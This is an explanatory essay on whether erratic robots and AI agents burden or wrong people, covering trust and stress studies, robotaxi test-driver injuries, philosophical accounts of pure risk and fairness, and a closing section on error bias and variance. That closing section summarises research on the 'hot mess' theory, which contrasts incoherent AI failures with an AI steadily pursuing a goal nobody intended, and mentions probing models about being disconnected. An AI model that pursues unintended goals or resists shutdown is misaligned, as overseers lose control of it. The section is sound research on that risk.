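But neither version of that robot was erratic. Both went to the same places in the same order, at no more than a slow walking pace. The result suggests that people who are busy with something else hardly notice when an orderly robot moves somewhat more smoothly. It can't show how they would react to one that lurched. Schulz and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people worked more fluidly with a robot whose motion made its goal clear than with one whose motion was merely predictable, so showing the goal may help more than moving gently.

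### When less trust is no harm

Pagliarani and colleagues cite experiments in which people's trust fell as soon as a robot became less reliable. The size of the errors and the order in which they occur also affect trust, and a run of errors near the end of an interaction has a particularly strong effect.

Someone deciding whether to hand a robot another cup has good reason to consider when it dropped earlier ones. Suppose two robots each drop two cups out of 20. Their success rates are the same, but a robot that dropped the first two may since have improved, while one that dropped the last two may be developing a fault.

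Trust is useful only when the machine deserves it. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to influence people's trust in autonomous machines, treats appropriate trust as the goal, rather than as much trust as possible. A customer who learns that an airline's refund agent changes its answer from call to call may stop believing it. That loss of trust protects the customer from accepting a wrong refusal. The harm is the time lost if the customer then spends an hour on the phone getting a second opinion.

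Too little trust in a robot can also do harm. A robot arm that twitches but never drops anything may make a worker so wary that they do the job by hand. Campagna and colleagues note that people who undervalue a robot can become overloaded, while those who trust it too much risk collisions and damaged equipment. Smoothing out harmless jitter could therefore help bring people's trust into line with the robot's real abilities. On an unreliable robot, the same smoothing could lead people to trust it too much, because it removes a visible sign that something is wrong.

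A study that finds only that people lost trust in an erratic robot is therefore weak evidence for the burden view. Stronger evidence would show that the robot burdens people even when they trust it exactly as much as they should.

### Stress when the odds are even

Stress is one such effect, and the best evidence about it comes from an experiment without robots or AI. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), 45 people played a 320-turn game. On each turn, the player saw one of two rocks and guessed whether there was a snake under it. Whenever there was a snake, the player got a painful electric shock on the left hand, whether or not the guess was right.

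The two rocks' chances of hiding a snake added up to 100 per cent. If one chance was 90 per cent, the other was 10 per cent. The chances changed every 26 to 38 turns, so players had to keep relearning them.

The researchers measured uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the player's estimate of the chance of a shock. It is 0 when the player is sure of the outcome, 0.09 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.25, the maximum, when *p* is 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues base their consistency score for AI agents on the same quantity, with the chance of success in place of the chance of a shock.

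Players rated their stress every few turns, and their ratings were highest when they thought a shock was about 50 per cent likely. When they were more uncertain, their pupils also widened and their skin conducted electricity better, which is a sign of sweating. Uncertainty accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in pupil size and about 10 per cent in skin conductance.

The burden view needs a test that holds the number of failures fixed, and this design comes close. If both rocks appeared equally often, about half the turns brought a shock, however predictable the rocks were at the time. The analysis of the stress ratings also accounted for how many shocks a player had just had. So the stress came partly from not knowing when the pain would arrive, as well as from the pain itself.

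De Berker and colleagues used the example of a football team to distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from events that nobody can foresee however well they know the team, such as the goalkeeper slipping. The second comes from not yet knowing how good the team is. The third comes from the possibility that the team itself will change, for example under a new manager. Stress ratings followed the first kind most closely.

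Experience with an erratic machine doesn't remove this kind of uncertainty. Someone who has learned that the refund agent approves 60 per cent of valid claims still faces an uncertainty of 0.24 on each call, nearly the maximum.

The result may not apply to every erratic machine, because the players were waiting for pain and had no way to avoid it. A person working within reach of a powerful robot arm is in a somewhat similar position, but someone waiting for a chatbot's answer isn't expecting pain and can usually check the answer or ignore it. That control may matter, since De Berker and colleagues cite classic experiments in which rats that could predict or control electric shocks showed weaker stress responses.

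Most machines on the market also fail far less than half the time. If a robot lurches on one movement in 1,000, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.001, or 1/250 of the maximum, so by this measure it should cause hardly any stress. It could still cause more, because the players' stress followed their own estimates of the odds more closely than the true odds, and someone who has just seen a robot lurch may greatly overestimate the chance of another.

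It is also debatable whether the stress harmed the players. Those whose stress tracked the uncertainty most closely were better at guessing where the snakes were, with a correlation of 0.37 for stress ratings and 0.62 for pupil size. De Berker and colleagues take this as a sign that stress helps people learn in dangerous, uncertain environments. A burst of alertness during a game is not an illness, but eight hours of it every working day might do damage, and a single laboratory session can't show whether it would.

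A robot that approaches quickly and comes close may also trigger an involuntary startle, according to evidence cited by Pagliarani and colleagues. People may flinch even when they know the robot will stop in time, so reassurance and experience may not be enough to prevent the reaction.

### The time people spend checking

Unpredictable software mostly wastes people's time. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* is the fullest account of what bothers users. Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI. Claude also sorted the answers into categories.

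Unreliability was the most common concern, named by 26.7 per cent of people, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3 per cent. People named 2.3 concerns on average, so unreliability was not necessarily their main worry, and concern about jobs better predicted how they felt about AI overall. But complaints about unreliability came largely from experience. Across all the interviews, 37 per cent of people mentioned that unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and about four in five of them had seen this happen. Nearly half of the lawyers interviewed had encountered it themselves.

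Checking AI's work can cancel out the time it saves. Half of the people interviewed mentioned saving time as a benefit, but 18 per cent said the gain could be illusory, nearly all of them from experience. Some said they had to check everything, while others said their employers now expected more from them. One American complained of a permanent "fact-check tax" from an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong.

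This is good evidence that unreliable AI is a burden, but not that *erratic* AI is, because the category includes both mistakes and the work of checking for them. One researcher described answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways". Some variation between answers might have exposed this steady error sooner. The participants were also all Claude users who had chosen to take part, so they may not represent people who tried AI and gave up on it.

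Unpredictable mistakes can take longer to catch than predictable ones. Take the two agents from earlier that each get 60 per cent of cases right. One always fails on the same tasks, while the other could fail on any of them. Suppose each handles 100 tasks and makes 40 mistakes, and a person needs three minutes to check a task. Once the steady agent's operator has learned which 40 tasks it fails, checking those takes two hours. The erratic agent's operator has to check all 100, which takes five hours. Both operators catch every mistake, but the second spends three more hours only because they don't know where the mistakes will be.

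This is the burden view at its most persuasive, since every customer gets the right answer in the end and someone still pays.

But consistency reduces the need for checking only if people can learn to tell in advance which tasks the system will fail. Kelly and colleagues found that the best current models keep failing the same few questions, which look no harder to people than the rest. A user who can't recognise those questions has to check every answer, however consistent the model is.

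### Injuries from sudden braking

Erratic driving has injured people as well as wasting their time. In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch reported on injuries to test drivers at Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, and Zoox, which belongs to Amazon. These drivers sit in self-driving cars while the software drives. TechCrunch obtained the records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety in the United States.

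*Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including sprains and whiplash. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo's contractor Transdev recorded 11 injuries for 2025, most of them from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason.

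Not all of these cases involve erratic behaviour. One driver needed 175 days off work after a Waymo car braked hard for children in its path, as a good human driver probably would have. But in at least two other cases, Waymo cars braked hard for no clear reason, perhaps because the software detected an obstacle that wasn't there. Zoox drivers described abrupt stops for road debris that did not exist. In another case, a Waymo car unexpectedly began to reverse, and its spinning steering wheel caught the driver's hand and bent it until the driver heard a crack.

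A stop for imaginary debris may not be erratic in the sense of varying from run to run. If a car brakes at the same shadow every morning, the mistake is consistent, and its test driver can learn to brace for it. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the cars would have done the same thing again. At Zoox, some of the sudden stops happened because the whole self-driving system shut down in response to an internal fault.

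Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles its cars have driven with people at the wheel. Zoox said it takes injuries to workers seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of test miles its fleet has driven. Current Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

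Twenty-four injuries may be few for that much driving. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose as the companies expanded and drove more test miles, so the increase doesn't show that the cars got worse. But the total mileage doesn't give an injury rate for the two years in question, and that rate would need to be compared with the rate for people who drive ordinary cars for a living. Many of the test vehicles were modified ordinary cars, such as Toyota Highlanders, so the figures may not apply to passengers in the finished robotaxis.

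These injuries count as harms under every definition discussed earlier. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) lists them alongside a fatal collision. It is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and doesn't represent the organisation's official view. The injuries are consistent with the outcome-only view, which counts any injury as a bad outcome, but they show that a count of collisions is too narrow a measure of safety. A car can avoid every obstacle, reach its destination and still put its driver out of work for five months.

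The test drivers' uncertainty also resembles that in de Berker's experiment much more than a chatbot user's does. A sudden stop can cause real pain, the driver can't know when the next one will come, and the job requires staying in the seat. If erratic machines cause harmful stress in anyone, they probably do so in these drivers, but the injury records cover only sprains and days off work and omit the hours drivers spend bracing for stops that never come.

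## Is inconsistent treatment wrong when nobody ends up worse off?

Test drivers who brace for a sudden stop and users who check every answer know how an erratic machine burdens them. But suppose a customer asks the airline's refund agent once, gets the money she is due, and never learns that the agent would have refused her in two runs out of five. There are good arguments that this did not harm her. Whether anyone wronged her depends mostly on what the airline had promised. Arguments from fairness help less than one might expect, because it is much clearer that answers are unfair when they depend on how a request is worded than when they depend on chance.

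### Worse off than what?

Most of the debate starts from the comparative account of harm. On this account, as Bowen (2022) states it in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, an event harms someone if and only if they are worse off, all things considered, than they would have been had it not happened. Harm doesn't require intent, so a tree that the wind blows onto someone harms them, and software can harm people in the same way.

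Whether the agent leaves anyone worse off depends on what the airline would have used instead. Compared with an agent that always pays entitled customers, it harms those it wrongly refuses $300 and leaves those it pays exactly as well off. If the airline would otherwise have used a program that refused everybody, the erratic agent leaves three in five entitled customers better off and none worse off.

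Some philosophers instead compare a person's situation after an event with her situation before it. Perry (2003) defends a test of this kind in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, and *What it means for an event to harm* uses a historical baseline and requires that the event cause the worsening. A customer who is refused a refund has as much money after the call as before it, so on a historical test the refusal harms her only if her claim has lost value. The customer who got her refund is unharmed on either test.

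Philosophers call her situation a "pure risk", meaning that the bad outcome never happens and she never knows that it might have. Their usual examples are more violent. In Bowen's example, a woman plays one round of Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The gun doesn't fire, and she never does it again. If the housemate finds out, she may be frightened, buy a lock or move out, but Bowen sets those harms aside because they come later and might never happen. Nearly everyone agrees that the woman did something wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether she also harmed her housemate.

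The answer could matter in court. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021) points out that many people think victims of wrongdoing deserve compensation only if they suffered harm. If a risk were itself a harm, the airline might owe something to every customer who spoke to the agent, including those it paid. But the law could also impose liability for risk without calling it a harm. Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends such a theory, which it takes from the philosopher David McCarthy.

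### Is the risk itself a loss?

*Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein, 2003) gives the best-known argument that inconsistent treatment is wrong even in such cases. It argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding risks they don't want, and that damaging a legitimate interest lowers a person's welfare. Exposing someone to an unwanted risk therefore harms them immediately, whatever happens next. The refund customer would surely have preferred an agent that applied the policy every time. On this argument, not getting one made her worse off, even though she received her refund.

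Bowen's main objection is that people usually want to avoid a risk only because they want to avoid what it threatens. Suppose a man hopes for snow only so that he can go skiing. It snows, but he never goes, so the snow did him no good. The refund customer likewise wanted a steady agent so that she would get her money, which she did.

Bowen suggests a test for whether a desire works like this, which can be adapted to the airline. Suppose the airline guarantees anyone it wrongly refuses enough compensation, for the trouble and worry as well as the money, that customers don't mind whether the agent refuses them. It would then be odd for them to mind the risk of a refusal.

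A defender of Finkelstein could reply that some people care, for its own sake, that the policy and not luck settles their claim, even when luck goes their way. This is easier to believe of someone claiming a refund than of someone at risk of being shot. Bowen accepts that people can have such desires, but then a pure risk harms only the people who have them. A sleeping housemate who simply wanted not to be shot would have suffered no harm, yet the roulette would have been just as wrong. Something other than harm must therefore make it wrong.

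Rowe raises a different problem, about when the harm is supposed to happen. In this example, a gun points at a man on a park bench, who hasn't noticed it. A machine tumbles 20 lottery balls and will fire the gun if it draws number 13. There is no risk before someone switches the machine on, and none once the ball is out, because the outcome is then settled. Any harm from the risk itself would therefore have to happen while the balls are tumbling. Now suppose someone who can predict the draw perfectly tells a guardian looking after the man's interests that 13 will not come up. The guardian would pay nothing to have the machine stopped. If the risk were itself a harm, the guardian should be willing to pay something.

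This perfect predictor is fairly plausible for an AI agent. The agent's "random" choices come from a seed, so someone who knew the seed and could reproduce the whole calculation exactly could find out the agent's answer before the customer called. If the answer was going to be yes, a friend who knew this would pay nothing to have the customer transferred to a steadier agent.

One can object that real guardians don't have this knowledge, and that people can reasonably want less risk given the information they have. Bowen defends Finkelstein in roughly this way, distinguishing what someone would want before the event from what they would want once they knew the result. Rowe answers that the risk then exists only in somebody's estimate, and an estimate can't damage anyone's interests. If a would-be killer loads a blank by mistake, she may think she has a one in six chance of killing her victim,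 but the victim is in no danger.

Rowe may dismiss estimates too quickly, since a reasonable estimate is often the best guide to what to do. But a choice can be unwise given the estimate and still cause no loss. A homeowner who skips fire insurance may be making a bad decision, but she loses nothing by it if there is no fire. Similarly, a customer would be wise to choose the steadier agent, but one who happened to get her refund from the erratic agent lost nothing.

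### Does a risk take away options?

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, agrees that a pure risk does no material harm but argues that it can damage a person's autonomy. He draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that people run their own lives only if they have a good enough range of acceptable options. Laying a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody walks that way or knows about the trap. A risk can narrow people's options in the same way, so it can harm them without their noticing.

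The argument might apply to the airline customer with a refundable ticket, who believes she can cancel and get her money back. In fact, if she cancels, she has only a 60 per cent chance of getting it back on the first call. So even if she never cancels, she has fewer dependable options than she thinks.

Oberdiek concedes that not every risk reduces autonomy, because a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone who lives and works in a city. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, finds the explanation of how an unnoticed risk reduces autonomy inadequate. Bowen adds that the argument can't cover everyone. A baby has no autonomy to lose, and someone asleep isn't choosing anything, but playing roulette with either is plainly wrong.

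The argument also applies to consistent agents. If each call is an independent draw, a customer who calls three times has a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one approval. She loses some time but keeps most of the option. An agent that wrongly refused her on every call would take the option away entirely, so if the harm is losing options, the consistent agent does more harm.

### Wronged by the airline, not by the agent

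Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, thinks that lost options don't explain what is objectionable about many risks. If a would-be murderer's bullet just misses someone, her main complaint will be that somebody tried to kill her, not that she lost the option of stepping to the left. For Placani, such an attempt denies the victim's equal moral standing. People have an interest in their dignity, so the attempt harms them even if the bullet misses and they never hear about it. This explanation also covers victims in a coma, who have no choices to lose.

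Placani's argument concentrates on people who create a risk because they want the harm to happen. The refund agent has no wants, but the airline using it can still show disrespect. Placani allows that reckless or negligent risks may also damage dignity, but does not work out which ones do. If the airline's tests revealed the three-to-two split and managers used the agent anyway because refusals save money, that would look like contempt for the customers. An airline that tested carefully and missed the problem would have made a mistake, but it is hard to see how that mistake would insult anyone.

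Rowe replies that the wrong doesn't depend on the risk. The would-be killer whose gun holds a blank treats her victim with as much contempt as if the bullet were real. Suppose the managers put the agent to work believing it was erratic, but an engineer had fixed it the night before without telling them. No customer would have been at risk, but the managers would have behaved just as badly. Their fault is in how they treated their customers, and the agent's erratic behaviour at most gave them the opportunity.

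Imposing a pure risk may still be wrong. Rowe thinks that a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian plausibly wrongs him, even if the pedestrian never sees the car, though less seriously than if the risk were also a harm. This kind of wrong occurs only if someone is to blame and had no good excuse for imposing the risk. People expose each other to small risks whenever they drive, and the chance of having to call back about a refund is minor by comparison.

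### Treating similar people similarly

Each customer faces risk individually. When two customers make the same claim and get different answers, they also have a complaint that the airline treated like cases differently.

Computer scientists have turned this idea into a formula. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe a decision procedure *M* that gives each person *x* a set of probabilities, *M*(*x*), over the possible outcomes. The procedure is fair if, for any two people *x* and *y*,

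D(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d* is how different the two people are for this decision, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for a complete one, and *D* is how different their chances are. *D* can be measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's probabilities for each outcome. This is a Lipschitz condition, like those that engineers use to stop robots from twitching. It requires that people who differ only slightly have only slightly different chances.

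Suppose two customers have identical claims, so *d* is 0. If the agent approves each with a probability of 60 per cent, D is also 0 and the condition holds, even if only one of them gets the money. Deciding every claim by a coin flip always meets the condition, as Dwork and colleagues point out.

Now suppose chance plays a smaller part but wording matters. A customer who writes "my flight was cancelled" has a 90 per cent chance of approval, and one who writes "they cancelled my flight" has a 40 per cent chance. The probabilities of approval differ by 0.5, and so do the probabilities of refusal, so D is half their sum, or 0.5. Since *d* is still 0, the agent is unfair. If it always approved the first wording and always refused the second, D would be 1, the worst possible score, even though the agent would have no run-to-run variation.

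This measure can be small even when two people face very different risks of a rare failure. If one customer has a one in 1,000 chance of a wrong refusal and another has a one in 100 chance, D is only 0.009. Dwork and colleagues offer an alternative, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's probabilities for any outcome. Here it is about 2.3, because the second customer is ten times as likely to be wrongly refused.

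This kind of fairness can require an agent to decide partly by chance. Imagine 11 customers whose claims get steadily weaker, each 0.1 away from the next. If an agent gives every claim a fixed yes or no, and doesn't treat all 11 the same, it must switch from yes to no somewhere. The two customers on either side of the switch have claims only 0.1 apart but get opposite answers. An agent would satisfy the condition if it approved the strongest claim with certainty, the next with a probability of 90 per cent, and so on down to zero. It would also give each customer in the middle different answers on different days.

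The airline could avoid this by declaring that a claim made one minute after the deadline is completely different from one made a minute before, so it matters a lot who sets the distances. Dwork and colleagues want the distances to be public and open to debate, and suggest that a regulator might impose them or a civil rights organisation might propose them. They admit that justifying a set of distances is among the hardest parts of their approach. Wording is an easier case than most, because hardly anyone would argue that two reports of the same cancelled flight should count as different because they are worded differently.

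Passing the test doesn't make an agent good. Dwork and colleagues look for the procedure that meets the fairness condition with the least loss by the decision-maker's own standards, and a coin flip would have a high loss. When everyone faces the same odds, run-to-run variation makes an agent inaccurate but not unfair in this sense.

### When is a lottery fair?

A refused customer may not be satisfied to hear that everyone had the same odds. The philosopher John Broome has given the best-known explanation of why equal odds can be fair. He argues that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, which can't be divided, a lottery gives each of them an equal chance as a substitute for an equal share.

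This defence doesn't help the refund agent much. A kidney is scarce and can't be divided, but the airline can pay every valid claim in full, so an equal chance of a refund is a poor substitute for the refund itself.

*Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as writing that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly as long as they all get the same amount, even if it is "none at all". Oddly, an agent that wrongly refused every refund would then treat customers perfectly fairly in relation to one another, while cheating all of them. Replacing it with the erratic agent would make things less fair but leave most customers better off. Anyone who prefers the erratic agent, as most customers would, must think that equal treatment is not the only thing that matters.

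Sensitivity to wording is even harder to defend as a lottery, because a customer tends to write in much the same way from one claim to the next. If the agent responds badly to the phrasing of people writing in a second language, those people will face worse odds on every claim, even though the results may look random from outside.

### Arbitrary once, or shut out everywhere

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues, using examples about jobs and loans, that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. A manager who interviews only applicants wearing purple shoelaces will probably miss some good staff. But an applicant who complains is in effect telling the manager to pursue the manager's own interests more efficiently, and it is hard to see why the manager would owe an applicant that. Rejecting people for their race does wrong them, but because of the reason for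 the rejection rather than any arbitrariness, since it may even serve the employer's aims.

Creel and Hellman respond in the same way to the demand that like people be treated alike. People are alike or unalike only in relation to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman may be alike as widget makers and unalike as basketball players. If hiring software picks one of two equally good widget makers and rejects the other, it is doing its job less well than it could, so the complaint is again about inefficiency.

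They also consider whether treating like cases alike might simply mean applying a rule the same way each time. They expect algorithms to do this, because an algorithm gives the same result whenever it gets the same input. Even when an algorithm includes some randomness, they say, its procedure as a whole is still reproducible. But the refund agent shows that a reproducible procedure can still be the wrong one. One could describe "approve in 60 per cent of cases" as a rule that the agent follows, but it isn't the rule in the airline's policy.

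Creel and Hellman also limit the argument to decisions for which nobody has laid down specific criteria, and they make exceptions for promises and for criteria that people have relied on, so it was never meant for cases like refunds. An airline may hand out goodwill vouchers erratically without wronging anyone, but it may not treat refunds that way if it sold tickets under a published refund policy, because customers paid on those terms.

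The exception clearly covers customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. Whether it also covers the customer who got her refund depends on what the airline promised. If the airline promised only to pay valid claims, it kept its word to her. If it promised to *decide* her claim under the policy, and the agent's answer depended on chance, the airline arguably broke its word even though she got the money. Similarly, an exam board that promised to mark every script would break that promise by picking grades at random, even for a student who happened to get the right one. This seems to be the best argument that erratic behaviour wronged someone it left no worse off.

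The case is not conclusive. The agent did read the policy, and a human clerk's decisions also depend partly on mood and the time of day. A promise to apply a policy can't be a promise of perfect consistency. But if too large a share of claims is left to chance, the agent is no longer deciding them, and 40 per cent of valid claims seems well past that point.

Creel and Hellman become more concerned when many organisations use the same software. They cite a report that over a third of the 100 largest American companies used the same program to screen job candidates. An applicant can go elsewhere if one manager insists on purple shoelaces, but has no alternative if every employer's software has picked up the same meaningless pattern from its training data. Separate programs trained on the same data can also share a pattern.

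Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 40 per cent of good applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in 9,500. If they all use the same perfectly consistent program, the chance is 40 per cent. The number of mistakes is the same, but the shared program's mistakes all affect the same people. Creel and Hellman think that shutting people out like this needs a justification, and that there is none when the program is arbitrary.

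They recommend breaking up the pattern, and one of their proposals is to add randomness, so on their view run-to-run variation can be part of the solution. Input sensitivity, by contrast, could create the pattern. If many employers used one model that reacted badly to a certain way of writing, people who write that way would get the same reaction from all of them. Using models from competing companies may not prevent this, since models from three such companies failed the same easy questions in the tests by Kelly and colleagues.

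### Rules that people can plan around

Philosophers of law have older objections to unpredictable decisions. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller told the story of a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. The king decides each case as it comes, keeps his rules secret and changes them constantly. When he finally publishes a good code, he acts as judge himself and gives rulings that bear no relation to it. Fuller thought that governing people by public rules treats them as able to understand and follow those rules, and that officials who depart from the published rules fail to respect this ability. The refund agent resembles the king as judge, because the policy is clear but the decisions don't reliably match it.

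Joseph Raz, whose ideas about options Oberdiek borrows, argued in a 1977 essay on the rule of law that law must be able to guide people's behaviour. People can plan their lives only if the law is fairly stable and predictable. But Raz compared predictability to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife better at its job whether the job is good or bad. A cruel law can be predictable, and people can easily plan around an agent that always refuses refunds, even if the refusals are unfair.

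This argument is much weaker against an airline's erratic agent than against one that decides on taxes or disability benefits. A state can force people to obey its rules and they can't easily leave, whereas a disappointed passenger can fly with another airline next time. Creel and Hellman accept that people have an interest in being able to plan, but doubt that they have a general right to predictable employers and lenders. Even relying on announced criteria may not give them such a right. If an employer interviews three well-qualified people, then realises that the job needs different skills and hires someone else, the employer doesn't seem to have wronged the three.

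Erratic decisions also make explanations less useful. Creel and Hellman give several reasons for requiring decision-makers to explain themselves: explanations help expose bad motives, let people correct false information about themselves, and show them what to change before they apply again. Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that her claim failed because she sent no boarding pass. If it would have approved the same claim on another run, the missing pass didn't decide the outcome, and finding it may not help her when she claims again.

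This is a real loss, but again it falls on someone who asked, was refused and wants to do something about it. The customer who was refunded got the money her plans depended on.

### Can software have power over someone?

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom seems to fit her case well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that freedom means more than being left alone. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten or ordered about, but the master could change his mind at any moment and nothing would stop him. Pettit calls this domination, and holds that it makes the slave unfree even if the master never uses his power. The refund customer might similarly object that, although nothing bad happened to her, she had to depend on a decision that could have gone against her for no reason.

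The difficulty is that we need not suppose the refund agent has a will of its own. Floods and dice also affect people without dominating them. Pettit holds that only an agent in the philosopher's sense can dominate, meaning a person or an organised group such as a company, and not merely a system. A slave has reason to flatter the master and keep out of his way, but a customer has no such reason when a rounding error decides the answer, and no reason to resent other passengers whose traffic on the server may have changed it.

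The airline, though, is an organised group with plenty of power over the refund, since it chose the agent, can overrule it, and decides whether customers may appeal. The customer's freedom therefore depends on those checks, not on how consistent the software is. If a person must review any refusal on request and apply the policy properly, the airline doesn't have arbitrary power over the claim, even when the agent is inconsistent. Without that review, customers are as exposed with a perfectly consistent agent as with an erratic one, because the airline can change the agent's instructions overnight. Erratic behaviour can make an appeal more urgent, but Pettit's theory gives no reason to object to the behaviour where a good appeal exists.

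### Which behaviour each argument reaches

Software's lack of a will matters only to some of these arguments. Software can harm people on the comparative account and fail Dwork's test without intending anything, but disrespect, broken promises and domination all require a person or an organisation behind it. The table shows what each argument supports when the behaviour has not yet led to anything bad.

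| Argument | Behaviour it reaches | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Finkelstein: unwanted risk | Any kind that puts something at stake | A harm only to people who mind the risk for its own sake |
| Oberdiek: narrowed options | Any kind that makes a real option unsafe or undependable | A harm in some cases |
| Placani: disrespect | Any kind that an operator knowingly inflicts | A wrong by the operator |
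| Dwork and colleagues: similar treatment | Input sensitivity, but not equal odds for everyone | Unfairness, which may be a wrong |
| Creel and Hellman: broken commitments | Run-to-run variation and input sensitivity | A wrong by whoever made the commitment |
| Creel and Hellman: exclusion everywhere | Input sensitivity in widely used models | Neither until people are shut out |
| Fuller and Raz: planning | Run-to-run variation and input sensitivity | A wrong mainly by public bodies |
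| Pettit: domination | None in particular | A wrong if there is no check on the operator |

Most of these arguments are about decisions, so they hardly apply to jitter, because a twitch is not a decision about anyone. Nobody has a claim to a smooth wave of a robot's hand, and two people who watch the same arm twitch have received the same treatment. Oberdiek's trap is the exception, because an arm that may lunge without warning makes the floor beside it unsafe to stand on. A worker at the next bench has lost the use of that space even if she never steps into it and the arm never lunges.

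## Is an AI that fails erratically safer than one that fails consistently?

If two AI systems make the same number of mistakes, the one that makes them at random is usually safer than the one that always fails in the same cases, as long as people can undo the damage. Random mistakes partly cancel out, and asking the system again often corrects them. They are no safer when a single mistake would be a disaster. Consistent mistakes are easier to guard against once someone has found them, but they are harder to notice, and every copy of the system repeats them.

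The difference also matters for forecasts about advanced AI. Some researchers expect it to fail mainly by accident, in a different way each time. Others fear that it will steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended.

### Splitting error into two parts

Statisticians divide a system's error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the system's average behaviour and the right answer, and variance is how widely its behaviour scatters around that average. If the error is the squared distance from the right answer, the two parts add up exactly:

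error = bias² + variance

Suppose the airline's refund agent receives only valid claims, and each run scores 1 if the agent approves the claim and 0 if it refuses. The target is then always 1. If the agent approves each claim on 60 per cent of runs, its squared error is 0 on those runs and 1 on the rest, which averages 0.40. Its average score is 0.6, or 0.4 short of the target, so bias² is 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Bias² and variance add up to the average squared error of 0.40.

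Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, here 0.24 / 0.40, or 0.6. A second agent always approves the same six claims out of ten and always refuses the other four. Its average error is also 0.40, but its answers never vary, so its error-incoherence is 0.

Taking a vote helps only the first agent. If the airline runs it five times on each claim and follows the majority, the claim succeeds when three, four or five runs approve it. These outcomes have chances of 34.6, 25.9 and 7.8 per cent, so the agent gets about 68 per cent of claims right instead of 60. With 25 runs it would get about 85 per cent right. The second agent stays at 60 per cent however many times the airline runs it.

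Majority voting makes an agent less accurate on any claim it usually gets wrong. If the agent approves a valid claim on only 40 per cent of runs, a majority vote over five runs will approve it about 32 per cent of the time. Voting moves a system towards its most common answer, so any errors that remain after a large vote are consistent ones.

### The "hot mess" forecast

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns a system that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, questioned whether very intelligent systems would be so single-minded, since people are intelligent but often a "hot mess" of conflicting aims. The evidence was a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, plants, famous humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how consistently they pursued their goals. Entities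 that ranked higher for intelligence generally ranked lower for consistency. But these rankings are only opinions, and an ant may seem consistent because it can do so little.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. These models all date from 2025 and are now well behind the best. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed faults in real software, and answered questions about AI safety, such as how they felt about being disconnected.

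The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software tasks, they scored each automatic test of the model's code 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then split the error as in the refund example. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a related formula based on logarithms. On the science and general-knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt after every three runs, so the scatter there includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as run-to-run variation.

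The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions on software tasks. This means that more of its error came from variation between attempts and less from a consistent mistake.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to inconsistency stayed level or rose slightly with size, though the results were noisy. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 did not.

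In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained very small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They suggest that the networks learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI determinedly pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They still worry about developers training AI to consistently pursue a badly chosen goal, and they think their results make that problem relatively more important.

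### Does long reasoning cause the scatter?

Models reason for longer about hard questions, so difficulty could explain the main result. To test this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question into a half with shorter reasoning and a half with longer reasoning. The two halves had similar accuracy, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. Because both halves covered the same questions, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the gap.

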